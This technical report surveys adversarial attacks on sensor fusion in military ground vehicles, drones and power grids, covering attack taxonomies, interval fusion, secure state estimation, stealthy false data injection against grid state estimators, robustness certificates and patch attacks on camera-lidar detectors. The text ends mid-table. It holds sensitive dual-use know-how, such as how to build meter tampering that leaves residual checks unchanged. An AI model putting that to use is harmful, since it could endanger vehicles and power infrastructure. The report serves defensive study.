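# Adversarial attacks on sensor fusion and automated decision systems in defence and industry

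## The systems, the attacks and the terms used to describe them

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors, or conclusions drawn from that data, into one estimate of the surroundings or of a machine's own state. Unmanned vehicles, drones, chemical plants and power grids depend on it because every sensor performs badly in some conditions, and another type can often compensate. The machine acts on the fused estimate, or a person reads it on a screen and decides what to do.

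An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make its estimate wrong. An attacker might fix a printed pattern to a vehicle, transmit a false radar or satellite signal, or tamper with the data used to train a recognition model. Researchers have published many such attacks, mostly on recorded data or in laboratories. It is much less clear how far their results hold for machines in operation.

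### One detection, from sensor to action

An unmanned ground vehicle driving across open country may come across a truck parked in its way. *RoadRunner* (2024) describes X-Racer, the software of one such vehicle, in unusual detail. X-Racer drives a converted off-road buggy at up to 15 metres per second, using four cameras and three lidars (laser scanners) but no satellite navigation. Military vehicles may carry more sensors. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for bidders at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), lists optical and thermal cameras, lidar, radar and GPS for a ground vehicle.

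The cameras record light from the truck, which shows its colour, outline and texture. Darkness, fog and rain degrade the image, and a single camera measures distance poorly. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo. A truck 30 metres away returns the pulse after about 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by 15 centimetres. Many such points form a point cloud, which shows the truck's shape in three dimensions but becomes sparser with distance.

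An automotive radar sends a radio signal of steadily changing frequency and mixes it with the echo. Its software computes the truck's range and speed from the difference between the two. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* that radar works well in bad weather, but its points are too sparse to trace an outline. The vehicle must also determine its own position. On the small off-road vehicle in *AlphaTruck* (2026), an inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and a satellite receiver supplies a global position when it has reception. Without reception, the vehicle must estimate its position by adding up its own movements, and the error grows as it travels.

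In X-Racer, a neural network gives every part of the camera image a label such as trail, vegetation or rock. The software filters dust out of the lidar data, attaches the labels to the remaining points and adds these points to a map 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 30 metres high. The map is divided into 20-centimetre cubes, and the truck appears in it as a block of occupied cubes.

Engineers can combine sensor data at different stages of processing. Early fusion combines raw data, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the pixel it falls on. Feature-level fusion combines the intermediate numbers that neural networks compute from each sensor's data. BEVFusion, a network that *RoadRunner* discusses, does this on a shared grid seen from above. Late fusion combines finished detections. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024) describes a racing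 team that chose late fusion for robustness. Each sensor produces its own detections, which all go to one tracker.

X-Racer fits none of these cleanly, since it puts finished camera labels on raw lidar points. A hazard visible only to the cameras never enters the map, because there is no lidar point to carry its label. Papers also differ in how they name and group fusion methods. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles, uses "early fusion" for a method that merges extracted features, which this report calls feature-level fusion. Ruan and colleagues instead sort methods by points, cubes and regions. Anyone comparing two results therefore has to check what the software merged.

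Late fusion needs a rule for deciding that a camera detection and a lidar detection belong to the same object. The usual rule projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and computes the overlap of the two boxes, known as intersection over union:

IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

If the IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, the software joins the detections. For example, both boxes might measure 100 by 100 pixels, with a threshold of 0.5. If one box is 30 pixels to the side of the other, they share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.54 and the software reports one truck. At 40 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43 and the match fails. Designers can have the software keep unmatched detections, which lets in more phantoms, or drop them, which loses more real objects.

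A tracker then links detections over time. Autoware, an open-source driving system, detects objects, tracks them and then predicts their movement. Its tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections. For each stream, the engineer sets whether the tracker may rely on it for an object's existence, size, class and orientation, and whether the stream may start a new track. A false detection from one stream can therefore register as an obstacle in one vehicle but not in another with the same sensors.

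X-Racer uses its map to compute a risk between 0 (safe to cross) and 1 (unsafe) for each patch of ground. A planner recalculates the path 30 times a second, looking five seconds ahead, and the controls turn the path into steering and speed. X-Racer takes more than half a second after sensing the ground to produce its risk value, and at top speed the vehicle travels at least 7.5 metres in that time.

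Some vehicles also report to a person. In a field trial in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), a ground robot drove 756 metres, reported what it found and received 21 updates from its operator. Although nobody was attacking it, the detection system produced one false positive and the tracker missed one person who was in full view.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, that errors in perception propagate and grow on their way to action. Khan and colleagues likewise describe each stage as relying on the one before. The stages do depend on each other in this way, but that doesn't show how often an early error affects the final action. A tracker can discard an error that lasts a single frame, and an operator can notice an implausible detection, such as a truck in the middle of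 a lake.

A factory or power-grid control room has the same structure. Meters measure pressure, flow and temperature, or voltage and power on the lines. Software compares the readings with a model of the plant in which, for example, water that enters a tank must either raise the level or leave. It computes the state that best fits all the readings, then calculates a residual for each meter, which is the difference between the meter's reading and the value predicted from this fused estimate. A large residual points to a meter whose reading is inconsistent with the rest. A controller then moves a valve or opens a breaker, or an alarm appears on an operator's display. The model is often based on physics rather than training, and an attacker is more likely to reach the meters through a network than by altering a scene. Factories that inspect their products by camera also use learned recognition.

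### Goals, points of entry and access

Most published attacks on perception pursue one of five goals. For the vehicle and the parked truck they look like this:

| Goal | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | The truck produces no detection | Collision |
| Create | A truck appears where there is none | Needless stop or detour |
| Mislabel | The truck counts as vegetation | The planner treats it as soft |
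| Shift | The truck appears beside its true place | The path clips it |
| Slow | The detection comes late | Too little room to brake |

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Hiding, creating, mislabelling and shifting objects are integrity violations, in which the system still runs but produces the output the attacker wants. Slowing the system is an availability breakdown. The third category, privacy compromise, covers the extraction of training data or of the model itself. For a vehicle, it matters mainly because an attacker can use a copied model to prepare other attacks.

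Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker alters an input after the model has been trained, producing an adversarial example without changing the model. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data or the model during training. A backdoor needs both stages, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents the same pattern to the finished system.

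The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional cyberattacks to other schemes. Jamming drowns out a sensor's signal so that the sensor returns nothing usable. It does not exploit a learned model, so on a strict reading the taxonomy excludes it. Spoofing makes a sensor accept a false signal as real. The taxonomy covers spoofing when the aim is to mislead a learned detector, but arguably not when the target is an ordinary satellite receiver. Fused systems are vulnerable to all of these attacks, so the study of attacks on them has to cover more than the NIST taxonomy does.

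Attackers can target a system at four points. They can change the scene, using an object of unusual shape or an adversarial patch (a pattern printed or displayed in one area that makes a vision model err). They can also send a signal into the sensor, break into the data link behind it, or corrupt the training data. Bastian marks eight points of attack on a diagram of a military system. Most are subdivisions of these four, and the others are tampering directly with the model and probing it for information. In 41 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the attack manipulates the sensors' input or direct output, and only seven studies target systems that fuse several sensors.

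Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's design, trained parameters and training data. White-box tests measure the worst case, and a fair test of a defence also gives the attacker knowledge of that defence, which makes the attack adaptive. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the design but not the trained parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to any customer. That reasoning applies better to a cloud service than to a battlefield, because an army cannot send trial images to an enemy's vehicle unless it has captured one. It would otherwise have to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Khan and colleagues found that black-box studies are largely confined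 to cameras, while work on lidar and radar mostly assumes white-box access.

### How researchers score an attack

Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the object's true box by more than a set amount. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident detections raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class of object, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

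Mean average precision (mAP) can hide how an attack affects individual classes. If a detector scores 0.80 on each of four classes and an attack reduces one class to zero, mAP falls to 0.60. It also falls to 0.60 if every class drops to 0.60, but the two outcomes are very different for the driver of a vehicle in the class that fell to zero.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as an attempt. Suppose a vehicle approaches the truck for three seconds while its camera takes ten frames a second, and a patch hides the truck in 27 of the 30 frames. The attack succeeds in 90% of frames, but if the other three are enough for the tracker to keep following the truck and the vehicle stops, the attack has failed for that approach. The rate also needs a baseline without any attack, because the tracker can make errors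 on its own, as it did when it missed a person in the field trial.

### Weather, faults and ordinary camouflage

Many sensor problems occur without an attacker. The racing team struggled with lens flare, glare, vibration and dust, and in the field trial wind blew leaves around the robot's lidar. Ruan and colleagues also list dirty lenses and blocked signals. Engineers design for such problems. X-Racer has a dust filter, and Autoware does not treat smoke, vapour or splashing water as obstacles. Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental failures from their taxonomy. DARPA's *SABER*, the public summary of the agency's programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, also distinguishes natural degradation from an adversary who controls the input.

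Unlike a natural hazard such as dust, an attacker can wait for the moment when interference will do the most harm and target the sensors that a given fusion rule relies on most. Independent faults seldom affect two sensors at once, but fog degrades camera and lidar together, so an engineer cannot conclude from a simultaneous failure that somebody caused it.

Camouflage is harder to classify. A net that soldiers hang over a truck to hide it from people may also hide it from a neural network, although nobody designed it for that. Bastian's briefing includes a decoy and camouflage among possible attacks on an infrared target-recognition system. Evidence from another field supports a broad definition. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped,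 masked or blurred images without using optimisation, so a definition that required a calculated pattern would have excluded all 100. It seems better to define an attack by intent, as a change someone makes to the scene or the signal in order to mislead the machine. But intent does not show up in sensor data, and smoke from a grenade may look much like smoke from a burning field.

### Why a dataset cannot settle the matter

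In March 2025 Bastian told prospective bidders that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Vassilev and colleagues wrote in a NIST document the same month that attacks have been demonstrated under real-world conditions. The two statements are compatible because the document's real-world evasion cases concern face recognition, fraudulent web pages and malicious software, and none involves a mobile machine that fuses sensor data. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that the agency is doubtful because most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

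An attack in the field succeeds only if four steps succeed. The attacker must get the object or signal into place. Its effect must survive distance, angle, light and the sensor's own processing. The model must then err, and the error must last through tracking, planning and perhaps a human check. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. An experiment on recorded data usually measures only the model's error. To take invented figures, if the model errs 90% of the time and each of the other three steps works half the time, the attack succeeds in about 11% of cases. For most published attacks, nobody has measured the real figures. Only 15 of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' review include any real-world test.

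A recording also stays the same whatever the system decides. A real vehicle may slow down or turn when it is uncertain, which changes the images it captures next. Many of these studies rely on KITTI, which consists of 14,999 images with matching lidar scans from about 50 scenes in and around Karlsruhe. Those conditions are quite different from driving off-road, in smoke and under fire.

Dataset results do not necessarily exaggerate the danger. A real attacker can try repeatedly, and can combine a patch with jamming or a break-in, which Bastian said no published work had yet done. DARPA was also presenting a new programme, so it had some interest in describing a gap. Bastian also said that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. If so, hardly anyone had tried these attacks under operational conditions, and the lack of demonstrations is weak evidence about whether they would work.

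## What theory says about errors, redundancy and detection

Mathematical proofs can settle some questions about attacks without field trials, such as how many intact sensors it takes to outvote a corrupted one, or whether certain false readings will pass every consistency check in a given class. These proofs rest on assumptions about the sensors and the attacker, and at least one assumption usually fails on a vehicle that fuses cameras and lidar with neural networks.

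### The attack as an optimisation

Engineers train a neural network by lowering its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. An attacker tries to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two efforts as one problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

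Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from S, the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the change in S that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which the engineer adjusts the parameters to make that largest loss as small as possible.

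If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in S fools the network. But nobody can compute that loss exactly for a large network, so researchers search for it by following the slope of the loss uphill. Mądry and colleagues repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches reached similar losses, and they conjectured that no other method relying on the slope would do much better. They also conceded that isolated changes with a much higher loss might exist. A search that fails to break a network therefore doesn't prove that the network is safe.

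S, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make, is hard to define for a fused system. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by up to a small, fixed amount. A painted board hung on the parked truck changes some pixels completely and others not at all, and it also moves lidar points and may alter the radar echo. If S limits each sensor's changes separately, it includes combinations that nobody could physically produce, and if those limits are small, it excludes the board. Their formulation also has the attacker maximise the network's loss, although a real attacker cares about whether the vehicle brakes.

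### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why tiny changes can have large effects. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute weight is 0.01. The attacker moves every input by 0.02, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the effects point the same way. The output then shifts by

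10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

If the attacker pushes the output from 1 to −1, the probability of "truck" under the usual logistic conversion falls from 73% to 27%, even though no input has changed by more than 2% of its range.

Random noise of the same size does very little, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the output typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. Good performance in dust or rain is therefore poor evidence that a system resists attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network that misread 89.4% of adversarially altered digits. Training it with random noise left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

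It is less certain whether real networks err for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and that attacks computed as if the network were linear work well. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described linearity as the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly by calculating exactly where a network's output bends along a line through its inputs. The output bent more often in the adversarial direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption of local linearity. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus on the cause.

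The arithmetic is still a proof for linear models. For these models, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that an adversarial example exists when the input lies closer to the model's boundary between two classes than to the true boundary. A change can then move the input across the model's boundary without changing the correct answer.

Few attackers can change 10,000 inputs by 0.02 each outside a computer, because that requires access to the data link behind the sensor. A patch changes fewer inputs by larger amounts. In the linear model, changing 400 inputs by 0.5 each also shifts the output by 2, so a patch covering 4% of the picture would be enough, provided that printing, distance and light don't alter its colours too much. The argument applies less well to lidar, where an attacker adds, removes or moves whole points.

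### Redundancy and common causes

Engineers add sensors in the hope that they will not all fail together. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of objects, and do so independently, both miss the same object in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Now suppose that one attack blinds both sensors in 8% of encounters, and that they miss objects independently in the other 92%. The joint miss rate becomes

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.089

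or about 9%, nearly all of it due to the attack. A third sensor of the same quality would reduce the joint rate without an attack to 0.1%. If the attack blinds that sensor too, the rate stays just above 8%. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and extra sensors protect against it only if the cause cannot reach them.

The calculation also assumes that the software accepts an object reported by either sensor. Under that rule, an attacker must defeat both sensors to hide the truck but only one to create a phantom object. If the software requires both sensors to agree, the attacker must fool both to create a phantom but can hide the truck by blinding one. Requiring agreement also raises the ordinary miss rate to 19%. A compromise is to use three sensors and accept an object when two report it, so that either attack requires control of two sensors.

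Only experiments can show how often learned models share a cause of failure, and one early result is discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on the same digits from different random starting points and combined their outputs. Changes to the images designed to fool all twelve gave the combined system an error rate of 91.1%, and changes designed to fool only one still gave 87.9%. They proposed that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change aimed at one also lines up with the weights of the others.

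Those twelve networks had the same design and received the same kind of image. A camera and a lidar measure different physical quantities, and a flat printed pattern may alter the colours in the image without moving any lidar points. The experiment is more relevant to a vehicle such as X-Racer, which has four cameras, if one network processes all their images. It is also relevant to feature-level fusion, where one network processes all the merged data and an error there affects the result from every sensor.

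### Fusing intervals

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a way to combine sensors that measure the same quantity when some of them are wrong. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number, and a working sensor's interval always contains the true value. The designer chooses f, the maximum number of faulty sensors the system has to tolerate. If no more than f of the n sensors are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The software finds the smallest and largest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the span between them.

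Suppose three sensors, at most one of them faulty (f = 1), measure the distance to the truck in metres and report [48, 52], [49, 53] and [30, 34]. Only points from 49 to 52 lie in two intervals, so the answer is [49, 52]. The third interval does not overlap the answer, so the software can mark that sensor as faulty. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that the answer always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are faulty.

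The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker controls two sensors. Suppose the truck is 50 metres away and the attacker makes the second sensor report [30, 34] as well. Two intervals now agree, so the software returns [30, 34], which excludes the true distance, and the intact sensor looks faulty. Setting f = 2 would keep the true distance inside the result, but that result would be [30, 52], which is of little use for deciding when to brake.

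An attacker who controls one sensor can still make the answer less precise. If the third sensor reports [0, 100], the answer grows from [49, 52] to [48, 53]. Marzullo proved how far this can go:

| Faulty sensors | Limit on the width of the answer |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | No wider than some intact sensor's interval |
| From a third to just under half | No wider than some sensor's interval, possibly a faulty one |
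| Half or more | No limit |

A designer therefore needs four sensors to tolerate one fault and still be able to rely on the width. In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) likewise found that the method performed well with up to a third of the sensors faulty.

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, considered an attacker who widens the fused interval until it includes unsafe values and the vehicle raises a needless alarm. In their model, the sensors transmit in turn over a shared data line, so an attacker who transmits last can choose an interval after reading all the others. They proved that in the worst case the attacker gains nothing from controlling the least precise sensors, while controlling the most precise ones can do the most damage. They advise protecting the precise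 sensors first and having them transmit first. They tried this order in simulation and on an unmanned ground robot called LandShark.

Rushby also discussed how a small change in one sensor's reading can make the fused interval jump, which matters for any system with brakes. Suppose four sensors report [48, 52], [49, 60], [50, 54] and [54.1, 58] in metres, and f = 1. The fused interval is [50, 52]. If the fourth interval moves down by ten centimetres, it touches the third and the fused interval jumps to [50, 54]. The controls can turn this jump into a jolt. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids the jump by giving [50, 54] in both cases, but its interval is sometimes wider.

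Learned perception undermines the assumption that an intact sensor's error has a known limit. A thermometer's maker can state how far off a reading may be. Nobody can give such a limit for the distance a network estimates from an image, even when the camera works perfectly, and a network that misses a truck outputs no interval for it. Marzullo also required sensors that fail independently. In addition, f has to cover ordinary faults as well as attacks, so a camera dazzled by low sun for a second uses up the one fault that f = 1 allows. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) tries to distinguish such faults from attacks.

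### Recovering the state from corrupted readings

Interval fusion compares measurements of one quantity at one moment. With a model of how the machine moves, software can also compare different quantities over time. A vehicle whose speed sensor shows 10 metres per second cannot stay in the same place. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked how many corrupted sensors such a model can compensate for. They described the system with two equations:

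x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The state x might hold position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C describes what each of the p sensors measures. The attacker adds e(t), which is zero for every intact sensor and can be any size for the others. The software knows A and C but not which sensors the attacker controls. It can recover the state exactly from T steps, with up to q sensors under attack, if and only if every non-zero z satisfies

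|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

where the exponent T − 1 counts time steps. The expression supp(Cz) is the set of sensors whose reading is not zero, and z is the difference between two possible states. In words, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose they differed on only 2q. An attacker could take over half of those sensors and make them match the false state, while the other half matched the true one. Either state would then explain the readings with q corrupted sensors, and no calculation could decide between them.

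The number of correctable attacks is therefore less than half the number of sensors. Five sensors allow at most two, three allow one, and two allow none. With only a camera and a lidar measuring the distance to the truck, software can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which is wrong.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems reach this maximum, in the sense that a randomly chosen A and C reach it with probability one. Real machines are not random, however, and can fall short of it. Suppose a vehicle has five sensors, for which the maximum is two corrupted sensors, but only two of the five ever respond to sideways drift. Two states that differ only in drift then give different readings on only those two sensors, so the condition holds only for q = 0, and one corrupted sensor is enough to make the drift ambiguous.

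The ideal method is to find the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the data, but this search takes too much computation to be practical for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster approximation, which corrects attacks only under a stricter condition.

The basic model used by Fawzi and colleagues has no measurement noise. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) allows bounded noise and compares the averages of different groups of sensors, but still requires a majority of sensors to be intact. Learned fusion is a harder problem because no fixed matrix C describes the output of a camera network, which depends on light, background and whatever else is in view. Fawzi and colleagues also assumed that the same sensors stay under attack, because breaking into a sensor takes time. That is reasonable for a hacked data link, but a patch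 beside the road may affect the front camera first and a side camera two seconds later.

### Residual tests and errors that leave no trace

Operators of power grids need to detect bad readings even when nobody is attacking. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual method. The control centre models its meter readings as

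z = Hx + e

where z holds the readings, x is the state of the grid, H follows from the grid's layout, and e is ordinary measurement error. If x̂ is the best-fitting estimate, the residuals are z − Hx̂, and the software raises an alarm if their overall size exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept.

Suppose two equally reliable meters measure the same quantity and both read 10. If an attacker adds 3 to one of them, the readings are 13 and 10, the estimate is 11.5 and the residuals are 1.5 and −1.5. A threshold of 1 on the overall size of the residuals would detect this. If the attacker adds 3 to both, the estimate moves to 13 and both residuals are zero.

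Liu and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen in a whole grid. The attacker picks any error c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) sets out the algebra. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The false readings are those that the meters would have shown if the grid had really been in the shifted state, so no test that uses only the readings and H can expose them. An attacker can also exploit the tolerance for ordinary error. In the example with two meters and a threshold of 1, adding up to 1.4 to one meter raises no alarm and moves the estimate by up to 0.7.

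Such an attack generally requires coordinated tampering with several meters, although *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) points out that an attacker can sometimes succeed with only a few because of the structure of H. In simulations by Liu and colleagues on a standard model grid with 1,122 meters, altering 10 was enough in most cases to give one chosen state variable a false value. They acknowledged that the attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and must reach meters that are often in protected substations. An experienced operator might also notice something odd. Liu and colleagues' equations are a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate for large grids.

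A defender can expose false but consistent sensor data by making the machine do something the attacker did not expect. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) add small disturbances to the control commands, chosen to move the outputs possible under an attack away from those consistent with sensors known to be secure. If the two sets of outputs no longer overlap, detection is certain. The method worked in simulation on a drone whose satellite navigation and lidar were both under attack. It needs some sensors that the attacker cannot reach and noise that stays within known bounds, and a vehicle in contested terrain may have neither.

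A learned fusion network has no fixed H, which makes both attack and defence harder. The defender can still compare camera and lidar detections, and a large disagreement may reveal an attack on one of them. But the defender cannot derive an alarm threshold from the grid equations. The attacker has no formula for an undetectable error and would have to create two false signals that agree in position, size and timing. A solid, full-size dummy truck avoids that difficulty because camera and lidar would both measure a real object.

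### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no change within a stated set S can alter the output. It covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay inside S.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to obtain one. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely moves this cloud of noisy copies, so the frequency of the answer can fall only a little. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

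R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. If p_B is unknown, 1 − p_A can safely be used instead, and the formula shortens to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the form given in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

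That is much smaller than the attacks on the linear model above. A change of 0.02 to each of 10,000 inputs has a size of 2, and the patch that changes 400 inputs by 0.5 has a size of 10. Certifying an image against that patch with p_A = 0.99 would require a σ of about 4.3. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would hide the truck. The 2019 paper also shows that no proof can give a larger radius without further knowledge of the network. Other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes.

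The certificate is also statistical, since the software estimates p_A from a sample that may be unrepresentative. Sampling takes time too. With 1,000 noisy copies per image and 30 images a second, the network would have to run 30,000 times a second.

Patch certificates suit a printed pattern better, because they assume the attacker can change a small area in any way. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) has a network classify many small pieces of the image separately and counts the votes. Suppose an image is 100 columns wide, each vote uses a band of 10 neighbouring columns, and one band starts at every column, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 10 columns wide touches 19 of the 100 bands. If "truck" wins by 70 votes to 30, the patch can at worst make it 51 to 49, and "truck" still wins. At 65 to 35 there is no certificate. The software can check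 every band, so the proof needs no sampling.

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) refines the count by examining which labels the patch could produce in the bands it touches, so it certifies some images that the simpler rule rejects. The other main family of methods masks pixels, according to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023).

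These proofs require a limit on the size of the patch in the image, but that size changes as the vehicle moves. A board that covers 10 columns at 30 metres covers about 30 at 10 metres. It then touches 39 bands, so "truck" has to lead by more than 78 votes. These proofs also concern a single label for a whole image, while a vehicle needs to know where each object is.

Certificates that cover several sensors are newer. *MMCert* (2024), which claims to be the first for models with several kinds of input, draws small random samples from each input and combines the resulting predictions. Most samples should miss the altered elements, but this becomes less likely with each additional sensor the attacker reaches. If 50 of 10,000 pixels are false, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about 60% of the time. If 50 of 10,000 lidar points are also false, samples of 100 pixels and 100 points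 are both clean only a little over a third of the time. The tests covered road segmentation (marking which parts of an image are road) and emotion recognition.

*COMMIT* (2024) covers physically meaningful changes, such as turning or moving an object. These are closer to what an attacker could do on a road. Certificates for one sensor do not carry over, because images and point clouds have different dimensions and turning a car changes thousands of values in both at once, by amounts that no simple per-pixel limit describes. *COMMIT* adds noise of different strengths to different parts of the input and takes a percentile of the resulting detections to bound how far a detected box can move. The proof applies only to the listed kinds of change and to the detector's output for one moment, before any tracking or planning. Neither method covers jamming.

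## Experiments on recorded sensor data

Most published experiments on fused perception use the same procedure. Researchers take a public dataset of recorded drives that pairs each camera image with the lidar scan or radar points from the same moment, with the true position of every object marked by hand. They run a trained detector on the original data and record its score. Then they alter the images, the points or both in software, run the detector again and compare the scores. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) is a benchmark for fused detectors under physical attacks on their sensors.

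Researchers test the system on the same frames with and without the alteration, so any difference in score comes from the alteration. Software can also repeat the comparison millions of times without endangering anyone. The main studies use two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI contains scenes from around Karlsruhe, and nuScenes contains hundreds of driving clips from vehicles with six cameras, a lidar on the roof and radar. The studies differ most in how realistic the alteration is. Some researchers simply blur the image, while others compute how a printed board would look in perspective, or how many laser pulses would hit an object of a given shape.

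### How a false image spreads through a fused detector

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried to defeat camera-lidar fusion by changing only the camera image. The detectors they attacked rely mostly on lidar. One of them, BEVFusion-PKU, has a published mAP of 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both. Since cameras add only 0.03 to the lidar score, an attacker who controls them would be expected to lower the combined score by little more than that.

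A simplified network shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Suppose it merges a camera feature a and a lidar feature b into

c = w₁a + w₂b

If a network merges a camera feature a and a lidar feature b into c = w₁a + w₂b, an attacker who changes a by Δ changes c by w₁Δ, even if b is intact. When w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.8, and both features stay in their normal range of 0 to 1, the camera can change c by at most 0.2. But if a patch lowers a from 1 to −9 while b stays at 1, c falls from 1 to −1. A small weight therefore limits the camera's influence only while its features stay in their usual range. Many networks rescale features between layers, which may keep them closer to that range, so this example shows only that the attack is possible.

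Cheng and colleagues tested six fused detectors and one that uses only cameras. They had full access to each model. The recording, from nuScenes, shows a vehicle standing at a traffic light, and the software projected a patch onto the road seven metres ahead of it. They computed the patch from the first 245 frames and measured its effect on the remaining 245:

| Detector | mAP without patch | mAP with patch |
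|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 |

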